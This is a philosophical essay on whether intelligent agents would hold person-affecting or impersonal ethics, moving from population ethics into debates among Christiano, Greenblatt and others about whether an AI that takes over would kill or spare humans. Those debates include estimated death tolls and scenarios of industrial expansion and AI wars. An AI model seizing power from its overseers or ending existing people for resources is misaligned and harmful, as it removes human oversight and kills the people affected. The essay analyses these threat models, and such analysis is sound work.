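# Whether intelligent agents would adopt person-affecting or impersonal ethics

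## What person-affecting and impersonal ethics are

Person-affecting ethics and impersonal ethics are two families of views about what makes one outcome better than another. They can agree when a choice doesn't affect who will exist, but they disagree when it does. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy being is not in itself an improvement. On an impersonal view, an outcome's value depends on how much good it contains, regardless of who enjoys it or whether they would otherwise have existed. Philosophers study choices about who will exist under the name population ethics, usually with human examples such as whether to have a child or how much to spend on preventing extinction. The distinction also matters for any agent, evolved or engineered, that can decide which beings will exist. An agent that cares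 about the people alive when it acts may treat those people very differently from an agent that cares about the amount of good in the world.

The contrast grew out of a common objection to utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should promote happiness. Critics said that a utilitarian must have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) answered that the critics had misread the doctrine. "Everyone should be as happy as possible" means that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, and it doesn't imply anything about how many people there should be. He imagined a country, Fervia, whose king promises the Fervians a great increase in their general happiness because a city of blissful Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness rises, but none of the original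 Fervians becomes happier. Narveson thought that parents who count their future child's happiness as a gain reason as the king does. In his view, coming into existence cannot make the child happier, because the child had no earlier, less happy state to compare with.

Narveson accepted that new people affect others, such as their parents, and that these indirect effects give moral reasons, but he denied that the new person's own happiness gives any. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings, and preferred the larger. Narveson called that preference a matter of taste. He pointed out that we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many as we can.

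Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, stated the person-affecting position in a much-quoted line: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, described it as a preference for "person-affecting" over "impersonal" principles, the terms now in use. Broome (2005) calls the underlying thought the intuition of neutrality and takes it to be our most common intuition about adding people. He shares it, but has also argued that one natural reading of it comes close to contradicting itself. To illustrate the intuition, Broome describes a couple who decide against having a child because their own lives will be better without one, though the child's life would have been good. Few people think the couple do wrong, and the child's good life does not seem to have been a reason to have the child, even one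 outweighed by the couple's own interests.

### Keeping, replacing and sharing

Suppose that an agent controls the resources on which ten existing beings live. Each of the ten has a welfare of 50, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The same resources could support 10,000 new beings at 20 each. The agent has three options:

- It can keep the ten and create nobody, for a total welfare of 500.
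- It can replace them, ending the ten and creating the 10,000, for a total of 200,000.
- It can share. The ten live as well as before on 1% of the resources, and the other 99% supports 9,900 new beings, for a total of 198,500.

The numbers are illustrative and cover only welfare from the moment of choice onward, so the ten get none if the agent replaces them. The example also leaves out fear, grief, broken promises and the other effects that killing people would have in real life.

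Total utilitarianism is the impersonal view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines the value of an outcome as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life. A total utilitarian agent ranks replacing first, sharing second and keeping a distant third. It prefers replacing to sharing because the 1% that the ten live on gives them a total welfare of 500, but could support 100 new beings with a total welfare of 2,000. If the ten could live equally well on less than a quarter of one percent, the agent would choose to share. According to the essay *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, the impersonal utilitarian wants there to be happiness because that is better from the point of view of the world, not for the sake of those who will enjoy it.

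Person-affecting and impersonal views can disagree about where a donation should go. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. Given to a malaria charity, the money saves a child who goes on to live 70 more good years. Given to an organisation that works against nuclear war, it raises the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds 700 years of good life in expectation, so an agent that maximises the expected total chooses it. The natural reply, which is the person-affecting one, is that the child exists and nearly all of those other people need never exist.

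The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is that it implies what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. As Greaves states it in *Population axiology*, for any outcome, however good, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. In the example, if the welfare of each of the 10,000 new beings falls from 20 to 0.1, their total is 1,000, still twice that of the ten. Defenders of the total view answer that intuition is a poor guide to very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. They can also point to several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle that looks compelling at first. Greaves notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way to resolve the conflict in all of these theorems.

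Replacement is a separate worry from the repugnant conclusion, since a total utilitarian agent replaces the ten even when the new beings have decent lives, at 20 each. Other impersonal views avoid the repugnant conclusion but still give the ten no special standing, and they favour keeping the ten here only because the new beings' welfare is modest. An agent that maximises average welfare would keep the ten, since 50 is more than 20, but if the new beings could have 60 each, it would rank both other options above keeping the ten. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each life before adding up. If that amount is 25, each new being at 20 counts as a loss of 5, and the agent again keeps the ten.

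### Who counts on a person-affecting view

A person-affecting view needs a rule for which beings count. Under presentism, only beings alive at the time of choice count. A presentist agent assigns 500 to keeping, 500 to sharing and zero to replacing. It refuses to replace the ten, and it has no preference between keeping and sharing because it counts the 9,900 new lives as neither a gain nor a loss. Once those beings exist, though, the agent counts them in full the next time it chooses.

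Necessitarianism is the view that the only beings who count are those who will exist whatever the agent does. The ten exist on every option and the new beings do not, so a necessitarian agent ranks the three options as a presentist does. The two views differ if five more beings will come into existence next year whichever option the agent picks. A necessitarian counts those five, while a presentist ignores them and would let them starve next year for a trivial gain to the ten today. Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism.

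Necessitarianism is awkward in its own way, because which beings count depends on which options are available. In a case from Parfit, a woman plans to become pregnant in a few months, and her child will have a handicap unless she is treated now. The treatment would not change which child she has. But she could also remain childless, so the child's existence depends on her choice, and necessitarianism gives the handicap no weight. Similarly, the 9,900 beings in the sharing option do not count as long as keeping is possible. If keeping were not possible, any new being who would exist under both remaining options would count.

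Greaves thinks that a third rule, actualism, may be the most popular of the three. It counts everyone who does or will in fact exist, so its verdict depends on what the agent does. If the agent keeps the ten, the 10,000 new beings never exist, and their welfare is no reason to have created them. If it replaces the ten, the 10,000 do exist, and their total welfare of 200,000 counts in favour of the replacement. Actualism therefore gives an agent little guidance before it acts.

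Suppose the new beings would have bad lives instead of good ones, each with a welfare of −20. A total utilitarian agent now keeps the ten, since sharing would bring the total down to −197,500. A strict presentist is still indifferent between keeping and sharing, even though 9,900 miserable lives depend on the choice. Most people find that indifference intolerable, so many person-affecting philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, which *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends. It is the claim that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would predictably be worse than no life at all, but no moral reason to create someone on the grounds that their life would be good. An agent that accepts the asymmetry keeps the ten when the new lives would be miserable, and is indifferent between keeping and sharing in the original example.

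Narveson had already argued in 1967 for the asymmetry between creating miserable children and declining to create happy ones. An agent fails in a duty to relieve misery only if somebody is miserable and the agent could have prevented it. Creating a miserable child meets this condition, but declining to create a happy child leaves nobody who is less happy than he might have been. The argument works if every duty concerns some particular person. A total utilitarian instead starts with a duty to see that there is as much happiness as possible, and an agent can fail in that duty without harming anyone.

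Person-affecting views also differ in how firmly they protect beings who exist anyway. Thornley calls a view hard if it forbids creating good lives whenever doing so harms such beings, and soft if it permits the harm when the new lives are good enough. A hard view forbids an agent to replace the ten, while a soft view may permit it but typically doesn't require it. An agent with a person-affecting view is therefore not necessarily safe for existing beings. *Repugnance and replacement* goes further and argues that many person-affecting views endorse in principle the involuntary killing of humans to make way for far better-off beings. Its exceptions include presentism and "narrow" necessitarianism, which never lets one person stand in for a different one. Some philosophers allow such stand-ins to deal with the non-identity problem, which arises because many choices change which people come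 to exist.

### How much extra weight the ten would need

An agent can give possible beings some weight without counting them in full. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejects the asymmetry and thinks that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. But in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, he also rejects total utilitarianism, partly because it could require us to let every living person suffer enormous losses so that the far future holds 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰.

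The simplest model of a position in between is an agent that adds up welfare but counts the welfare of existing beings w times as much as that of new ones. In the example, keeping is then worth 500w, sharing is worth 500w + 198,000, and replacing is worth 200,000. The agent prefers sharing to replacing when

500w + 198,000 > 200,000,

which means that 500w must exceed 2,000, and w must be above 4.

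| Weight w | Keeping | Sharing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 198,500 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 203,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 448,000 | 200,000 |

Keeping is never the best option, however large the weight w is, because the ten lose nothing by sharing and the new beings count for something. But w has to pass 400 before the agent prefers keeping to replacing. So a modest weight protects the ten only if sharing is possible and they lose little by it. An agent with a weight of 10, or even 100, would end the ten if its only options were to keep or replace them.

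The threshold of 4 is the welfare that new beings could get from the ten's share of the resources (2,000) divided by the welfare that the ten get from it (500). If the ten needed 10% of the resources to live as they do, w would have to exceed 40. If they still needed 1%, but the resources could support a million new beings at 20 each, w would have to exceed 400. *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* makes the general point that even if possible people count for less, as the economist Partha Dasgupta recommended in 1989, there are cases in which adding enough of them gives the larger sum. No fixed w is therefore high enough for every number of new beings. A view that gives possible people no weight avoids this problem, as does a rule against killing.

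### Partiality, belief and motive

Greaves calls presentism, actualism and necessitarianism "non-impartial" theories because each divides all possible persons into some who matter and some who do not. This differs from partiality in the ordinary sense, which means favouring one's own. A presentist counts all ten beings alike, including strangers and enemies, and Narveson's formula was about everyone who exists. An agent that cared only for two of the ten, because they were its kin or its makers, would be partial and might sacrifice the other eight. Partiality can also work against existing beings, since an agent might regard the 10,000 as its own descendants and the ten as obstacles to them. Evidence that a creature favours its own is therefore weak evidence that it has person-affecting concern, and vice versa.

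People often confuse three questions: which ethics is correct, which an agent would come to believe, and which would move it to act. An agent might be convinced that replacing is the best of the three outcomes and still share, because it is fond of the ten or because it accepts a side constraint. A side constraint is a rule, such as a ban on killing, that limits what anyone may do to promote the good. Or the agent might think total utilitarianism is false and replace the ten anyway, because it wants there to be many new beings.

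By the time of *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson has given up utilitarianism and grants that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. He treats why that goodness should matter to us as a separate question. He answers that it simply does matter to parents and benevolent people, and that it may matter to others because good neighbours are useful. He has no argument that would make it matter to everybody. He writes that "Our values are what move us to do what we do", and that the values of possible people do not move us.

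If he is right about that, a proof that neutrality is inconsistent would bear on whether neutrality is correct, and it might change the beliefs of an agent that values consistency. It would change how the ten fare only if that agent's motives followed its beliefs. Philosophers' low opinion of presentism is also weak evidence of how agents would act, because an agent can care only about the beings alive around it without holding any theory about whom to care about.

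## The view that intelligent agents will care about existing beings

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), argued that an AI that seized control of the world might well care a little about the people alive at the time. He was answering Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect such an AI to kill everyone because it would have other uses for the matter and energy that people depend on. Christiano agreed that an AI takeover would probably be a terrible mistake, but he objected to their near-certainty that the AI would not care at all about existing people.

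Christiano used "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean concern for whatever weak agents happen to exist. His main example was cows. He thought people care, a little, about whether the actual cows get what the cows want. If people only liked the look of cows, they could replace them with objects designed to look even better. People do kill cows when it serves some other purpose, though not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano thought it safe to say that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of existing weak agents, with cows getting a small part of that. He offered no spending data to support this. Soares doubted that human concern for other creatures takes this form.

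Christiano noted in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which would make a millionth about $100 million a year. He pointed out that most societies would spend far more than $100 on many goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods hardly anyone believes in.

Christiano guessed that a powerful AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. Most of that gain comes from speed, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable during its industrial expansion might lose about a month. An AI as kind as humans would therefore be at least a thousand times kinder than it needed to be to spare them. Soares had raised the possibility that an AI would store people's brain states and run them later, which many people would regard as death.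 Christiano replied that this possibility matters if an AI would give up only a trillionth of its resources for humans, but that if it would give up a billionth, he didn't think humans would have to die at all.

Kindness in this sense is much weaker than a person-affecting ethics. It covers roughly the same beings as presentism, but an agent could have it and still devote nearly all its resources to creating new happy beings, or to something no human values. Christiano's argument also depends on existing beings needing very few resources to stay alive. The ten beings in the earlier example needed 1% of the resources, so an agent willing to use only a millionth on them would have let them die.

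### From one kind species to other minds

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano estimates that they are more than a millionth kind. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would be less than a trillionth kind. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, and Christiano asked why humans would be so unusual. One observation provides some evidence, though not much. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating probabilities without prior knowledge of how common a trait is. If the only observed case has the trait, the rule gives a two-thirds probability that the next one will too. But applying the rule here assumes that human and AI minds are drawn from the same population, which Christiano's opponents deny.

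He also thought that messy motives make some kindness likely. People want a great many different things, so there are many places where a little kindness could turn up. Christiano put this in words, but a formula shows how it works. If an agent has N independent preferences of equal size, and each has a probability p of being kind, then the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

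With a trillion independent preferences and p at one in a trillion, the probability that at least one is kind is about 63%. If p is ten times larger, the probability is above 99.99%. But if the preferences fall into only a hundred blocks, each entirely kind or entirely unkind, then with p at one in a trillion the probability drops to one in ten billion. So for the probability to be high, an agent needs many preferences that are varied and largely independent of each other.

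Christiano said he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind. He argued that a creature loses almost nothing by giving up a millionth of its resources, so selection barely acts to remove kindness at that level. Selection for such a tiny amount would also be too weak to produce it. Whether a mind has it depends on accidents of how that mind forms, and Christiano thought nobody understands those well enough to be confident that AI systems will have none.

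Training could make AI systems kind in several ways. Developers train them in settings that reward kindness to humans, and train them to imitate humans, who are often kind. Users also expect them to seem kind. Christiano thought these pressures were at least as direct as the ones that made humans kind, since nobody was deliberately trying to make humans kind and humans had, if anything, stronger incentives to be unkind. One worry is that training rewards kind behaviour, which a system could produce without caring about anyone. Partly for this reason, one participant in the exchange still thought AI systems were unlikely to be kind, though after reading Christiano they raised their estimate of the chance that evolved aliens would be kind to above 5%. The worry is reasonable but not decisive, because evolution also selected for behaviour and humans still came to care about others.

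Christiano also anticipated the objection that any evolved species could use this reasoning to conclude that most minds share its own peculiarities. He accepted that the objection holds for art, because only a species that likes art would ask whether an AI will like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, will want to know whether the AI will kill it. Kindness therefore didn't lead humans to the question, so human kindness counts as an ordinary observation. This seems right, but a milder bias may remain, since a species probably has to cooperate on a large scale to build an AI, and cooperative species may be kinder than most. If so, the human case is better evidence about other species that build AI than about the AI systems they build.

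Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that helped make humans kind. For example, they needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky concluded that evolved aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems almost none. Christiano argued instead that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have accidents of their own that do the same. With many such factors, he argued, the differences between minds will tend to average out.

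Which of them is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes and a mind has an even chance of having each one. If kindness requires all ten, about one mind in a thousand will be kind, but if any one is enough, about 999 in a thousand will be. Christiano thought that the causes add up, and he saw no argument that the human settings were unusually favourable.

Christiano did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not yet very clever, and if it had kept optimising them as they got smarter, they might eventually have become less kind. But developers keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano thought this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage during training, though he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage would lose it.

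The argument from messy motives also implies that an AI might enjoy having power over others or watching its enemies suffer, since a trillion small preferences could include these as well as kindness. When another participant pressed this point, Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He thought that training pushes AI systems towards spite far less than evolution pushed humans, because he saw nothing for an AI to gain from spite in training. The critic answered that an AI might learn spite by competing against other AI systems, or from a developer's attempt to teach it a sense of justice. Christiano's argument is therefore a fair reply to people who expect complete indifference, but a much weaker one to people who fear that an AI will care about humans in the wrong way.

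### Why he still expected billions of deaths

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. The same year, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. He warned readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure.

The 50% is compatible with his case for kindness because he considered war between powerful AI systems, rather than indifference to humans, the most likely cause of deaths. AI systems as a group would give up very little by sparing humans, but an AI that is fighting a rival may lose a large share of everything if it falls a few days behind. A weak AI might also kill many people during its takeover, perhaps to carry out a threat or because it couldn't control them otherwise. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or might want the Earth in particular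 for a giant data centre. A tiny amount of kindness would not stop an AI from killing people in any of these cases.

The other 50% also isn't Christiano's estimate of how likely kindness was, because it includes cases where an AI spares humans for strategic reasons, such as deals with other powerful agents. As far as he could separate the two, he considered these reasons more important than kindness for its own sake. An AI that keeps people alive because somebody else will reward it may not care about existing beings at all.

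### A budget or a weight

Christiano measured kindness in several ways. He asked how much of its resources an agent would give to weak agents, and how heavily it weighs their preferences against its other aims. He also suggested thinking of an agent as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. These measures can give very different results, and his argument works for only some of them.

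Suppose an agent sets aside a fixed fraction of its resources for existing beings, as a household might set aside part of its income for charity. If that fraction is a millionth, and sparing the beings would take a billionth of its resources, the agent spares them no matter how large the universe is or how much good the agent could do elsewhere with that billionth.

However, a weight of a millionth or a trillionth on existing beings' welfare would make no practical difference to an agent that adds everything up in a single sum. In the example of the ten beings, such an agent preferred sharing to replacing only if the weight on their welfare was above 4.

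Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, met this objection when he published *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in 2025. One commenter supposed that sparing the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion that the AI could reach, which is a tiny fraction but still a hundred billion stars. The commenter added that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit money on apples.

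Another reader of the Redwood Research post gave a numerical example. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each human it kills and can gain 1,000 points from each star. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to spare them, which is far more than the solar system. But if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would forgo 100 trillion points, so it would kill them. It would spare them only if it valued each person at more than 12.5 stars. An AI willing to use just over a billionth of its resources to spare people would give up the galaxy.

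Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He agreed that an agent that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, since they just happened to be using the matter first. But he thought people aren't like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. His reply answers the charge that he had confused a small weight with a small budget, but it doesn't show that an AI will have such a budget. One critic thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect one in a superintelligence, arguing that indifference to how much is at stake is a human quirk that would badly damage an advanced mind's other abilities.

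The critic's point is too strong, because a perfectly consistent agent can behave as if it had a budget. Let R be the agent's total resources and x the part that it gives to existing beings, and suppose it maximises

a · ln x + (1 − a) · ln(R − x),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The best choice is x = aR, so the agent gives existing beings the fraction a however large R becomes. The logarithms mean that each doubling of the resources for either purpose adds the same amount of value. A total utilitarian's aims don't have this shape, since twice as many equally happy beings are twice as good. A little extra kindness is thus least useful in just the kind of agent that existing beings have most reason to fear, unless that agent also accepts a rule against killing.

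The distinction also affects the argument from messy motives. If an agent divides its resources among its preferences, a preference that controls a billionth of them can secure human survival, provided survival takes no more than that, whereas if the preferences vote, one with a billionth of the votes always loses. Christiano's comparison with an economy assumes something like the first arrangement. Human behaviour gives this assumption some support, since people and governments spend on many causes at once. How a powerful AI would settle conflicts among its preferences is an open question, and his argument depends on the answer as much as on the AI having the relevant preferences.

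### Greenblatt's estimates and the replies to them

Greenblatt's notes start from a takeover in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Given such a takeover, he guessed that about 50% of living people would die in expectation and that human extinction was about 25% likely. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He divided the deaths by cause:

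| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AI systems that want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |

Kindness matters most for whether people survive the AI systems' industrial expansion. Greenblatt thought that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI systems by less than a month and take well under a billionth of their long-run resources. Keeping people only as digital copies might use about a trillionth. He gave perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to spare humans, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, so he thought there was roughly a 70% chance that the motive would exist and suffice. He also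 gave perhaps a 30% chance to a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI systems' resources, which would help where a tiny one fails.

AI systems might fail to act on a small motive because they are impatient or racing each other, or they might never get around to it. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very low priorities that require very few resources and are unlike the other things they are doing. This is a problem for Christiano, since humans are his only example of a kind mind, though Greenblatt thought that AI systems in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do better.

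The 85% includes reasons other than kindness for an AI to keep humans alive. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expected that others might offer an AI something in return for doing so. The AI might meet aliens who care about humans, or it might engage in acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. In the discussion of the *Notes*, he at one point gave a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive. In another comment, after further reflection, he gave a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided that the AI cares about trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions held,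 the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. Greenblatt said that they are correlated, so on his assumptions the figure would be lower. Without trade, the chance is 35%, and only this part is an estimate of how likely an AI is to care about existing beings.

Some readers gave kindness much lower odds. The reader who proposed the points for humans and stars put the chance that training gives an AI such preferences at about 1%, reasoning that if an AI's concern survived great increases in its power, developers would have largely succeeded in aligning it, and it wouldn't take over. Greenblatt, by contrast, thought a small preference of this kind was reasonably likely even if developers made no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful. Another commenter put the chance at no more than about 25% and favoured a much lower figure. None of these estimates comes from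 a test of AI systems, and the disagreement between 1% and 35% mostly reflects different ideas of how specific a target kindness is. Other participants in the 2023 exchange expected kindness not to last once an AI, or even a human, had reflected on it for long enough.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it killed that many. Before writing the notes, he lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to about 20% and put the chance of more than half dying at about 40%. After the notes appeared, he became a little more pessimistic about industrial expansion and raised the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to perhaps 35%.

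A critic of the notes expected about 89% of people to die if AI systems took over, and thought it very unlikely that roughly half would survive. The critic argued that people would fight back if they saw their planet becoming uninhabitable, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to be kind enough to choose a harder, non-lethal route to power but not mind killing billions afterwards.

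## The view that intelligence leads to impersonal ethics

Christiano's case for kindness depends on accidents in how minds form. An older tradition holds that an agent that reasons well enough will see that its own good, or its family's, has no special importance. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave this idea its best-known form in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that one individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view of the universe", and he thought careful reflection shows this to be self-evident. Philosophers call the principle universal benevolence.

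Sidgwick couldn't show that a rational agent has to follow the principle of universal benevolence. He found egoism, the principle that each of us has reason to pursue only our own good, just as credible, and the two principles conflict. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason and ended his book in despair over it. If he was right, an intelligent agent could choose egoism over universal benevolence without making any mistake in its reasoning.

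### An argument from evolution

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They were answering the philosopher Sharon Street, who had argued that evolution is a problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Natural selection favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors to reproduce, and true ones had no obvious advantage, so if independent moral truths exist, our beliefs would match them only by luck. This is a debunking argument, which removes the grounds for a belief by tracing it to a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

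In defence of utilitarianism, De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that natural selection explains some moral beliefs much better than others. Crisp (2025) summarises their reasoning in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, so evolution favoured it. But creatures that can reason may also discover truths that don't help them survive, and the principle of universal benevolence could be one of them. If we can know it by reason alone, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal, and this would apply to intelligent agents in general.

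As evidence of convergence, the two cited leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp answers that these traditions mostly base kindness on social roles or reciprocity, which are very different from an abstract utilitarian principle. An egoist could also point out that the same traditions treat some self-love as reasonable or even required.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, expect natural selection to produce concern for oneself, one's kin, people one can cooperate with, and the members of a group of at most about 200. Sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers would seldom have been the best way to spread one's genes. They conclude that selection explains partiality and self-interest but not universal benevolence, so the explanation removes support only for the first two. They call the argument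 "persuasive but not decisive".

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that parts of ordinary morality survive the same test. For example, many people think we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative, and selection doesn't explain that either. Singer and de Lazari-Radek seem right to reply that this judgement follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers the larger benefit if other things are equal, so the family tie isn't needed to justify it.

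Crisp's own objection is harder to answer. He argues that natural selection should produce something like concern for kin with an extra bias towards oneself, and that pure egoism departs from this just as pure impartiality does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that pursuing one's own interests usually helps one to reproduce, while making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't. This may explain why we find egoism more tempting than impartiality, but it doesn't show that reason led anyone to impartiality.

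Universal benevolence might also be explained as an extension of feelings that evolved for life in small groups. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin describes how small tribes merged into nations, and he thought that people would then extend their sympathies to their new compatriots and eventually to everyone. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* uses this history to suggest that selection may have shaped inclusive moral judgements indirectly, even if it didn't favour them directly. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, likewise argues that both benevolence and self-interest are open to debunking.

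### Kahane's dilemma

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Guy Kahane (2014) had already raised an objection that works even if selection can't explain universal benevolence. He points out that the principle requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To act on it, an agent needs further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad. But that belief is one of the easiest to explain by selection, because animals that enjoyed injuring themselves would have left few descendants.

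De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma. If an evolutionary origin undermines the belief that we may favour our families, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. They could say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but defenders of partiality can say the same about their own belief. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly calls the strategy "unstable in both directions".

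In 2012 the two had replied that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, these explanations give no reason to prefer one theory over another. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great, and who then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great, and it would be strange for them to keep arguing about why he is.

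Kahane thinks that a few unusual theories of well-being might survive if we rejected every belief that has an evolutionary explanation. On one, a good life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, and on another, of celibate communion with God. An agent that accepted only the surviving beliefs might therefore be perfectly impartial and see nothing wrong with suffering, which would make it very different from the utilitarian Sidgwick had in mind.

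One might answer that we know pain is bad because we can feel that it is. Kahane doubts this, because knowing what pain is like isn't the same as perceiving that it is objectively bad. He also notes that feeling would be a different route to moral knowledge from the general powers of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer relied on. If feeling did provide this knowledge, convergence on utilitarianism would depend on certain experiences as well as intelligence, and an artificial agent might not have those experiences.

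Kahane's dilemma is a strong objection to using evolution against partiality. It removes the main support for the prediction of convergence, because if evolution doesn't discredit partiality, intelligent people who reflect and remain partial may not be making a mistake. Universal benevolence could still be true, since, as Kahane stresses, debunking bears on whether we have grounds for a belief, not on whether it is true.

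### Whether AI systems would be utilitarians

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked how much a total utilitarian should mind if developers failed to give AI systems human preferences. He thought the answer was unclear, because such "unaligned" systems might be at least as utilitarian as humans. He based his argument less on the power of reason than on how far humans fall short of total utilitarianism. Few people are total utilitarians. The wish to have children is becoming less common, and Barnett thought that people usually create other conscious creatures for some further purpose, such as meat. Many people also want to preserve wild places that could instead support huge numbers of happy digital minds.

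Barnett argued that AI systems that learn from human writing would probably pick up human concepts of what is valuable, without necessarily sharing these attachments. He also expected sophisticated AI systems to be conscious. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may arise fairly easily. If AI systems are conscious, he thought, it would be natural for some of them to care about conscious experience. He guessed, without giving measurements, that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average human.

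Some of Barnett's argument does not bear on which ethics AI systems would adopt. He pointed out that conscious machines that enjoyed making paperclips would add to total well-being. This gives utilitarians a reason to welcome such machines, but the machines themselves would care about making paperclips rather than about total well-being.

Greenblatt objected in the comments that Barnett was mostly discussing the wrong things. He expected nearly all the value in such a future to come from agents who deliberately set out to create it, so the habits of the average person matter little. Suppose people with 10% of all resources think hard about ethics and want to do as much good as possible, while those with the other 90% compete for status. The second group might spend its money on land on Earth and the prettiest stars, and the first could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. Greenblatt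 therefore wanted to compare morally thoughtful humans with whichever AI systems would do something similar.

Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans to converge substantially on views like his own, which he called "utilitarian-ish". He expected notably less agreement with AI systems, because he thought current training methods would give them complex, specific and somewhat distorted values. Even if an AI wanted to create good experiences, its idea of a good experience might differ so much from his that he would find the result a hundred times less valuable than it could have been.

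Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as one that creates another happy AI. Greenblatt answered that purely selfish agents would create far fewer beings. Barnett also complained to another participant that people who expect human values to converge on reflection seldom check that expectation against how humans behave.

That participant asked why any humans are utilitarians. If part of the answer is that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, AI systems that lack these are less likely to become utilitarians. Animals learn partly through pain, but in standard AI training a separate process adjusts the system, which never receives its reward as an input, so there may be nothing for it to feel. Barnett doubted that emotional empathy matters much, though his evidence was anecdotal. The participant agreed that AI systems might be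 more utilitarian than humans but saw no strong reason to expect it.

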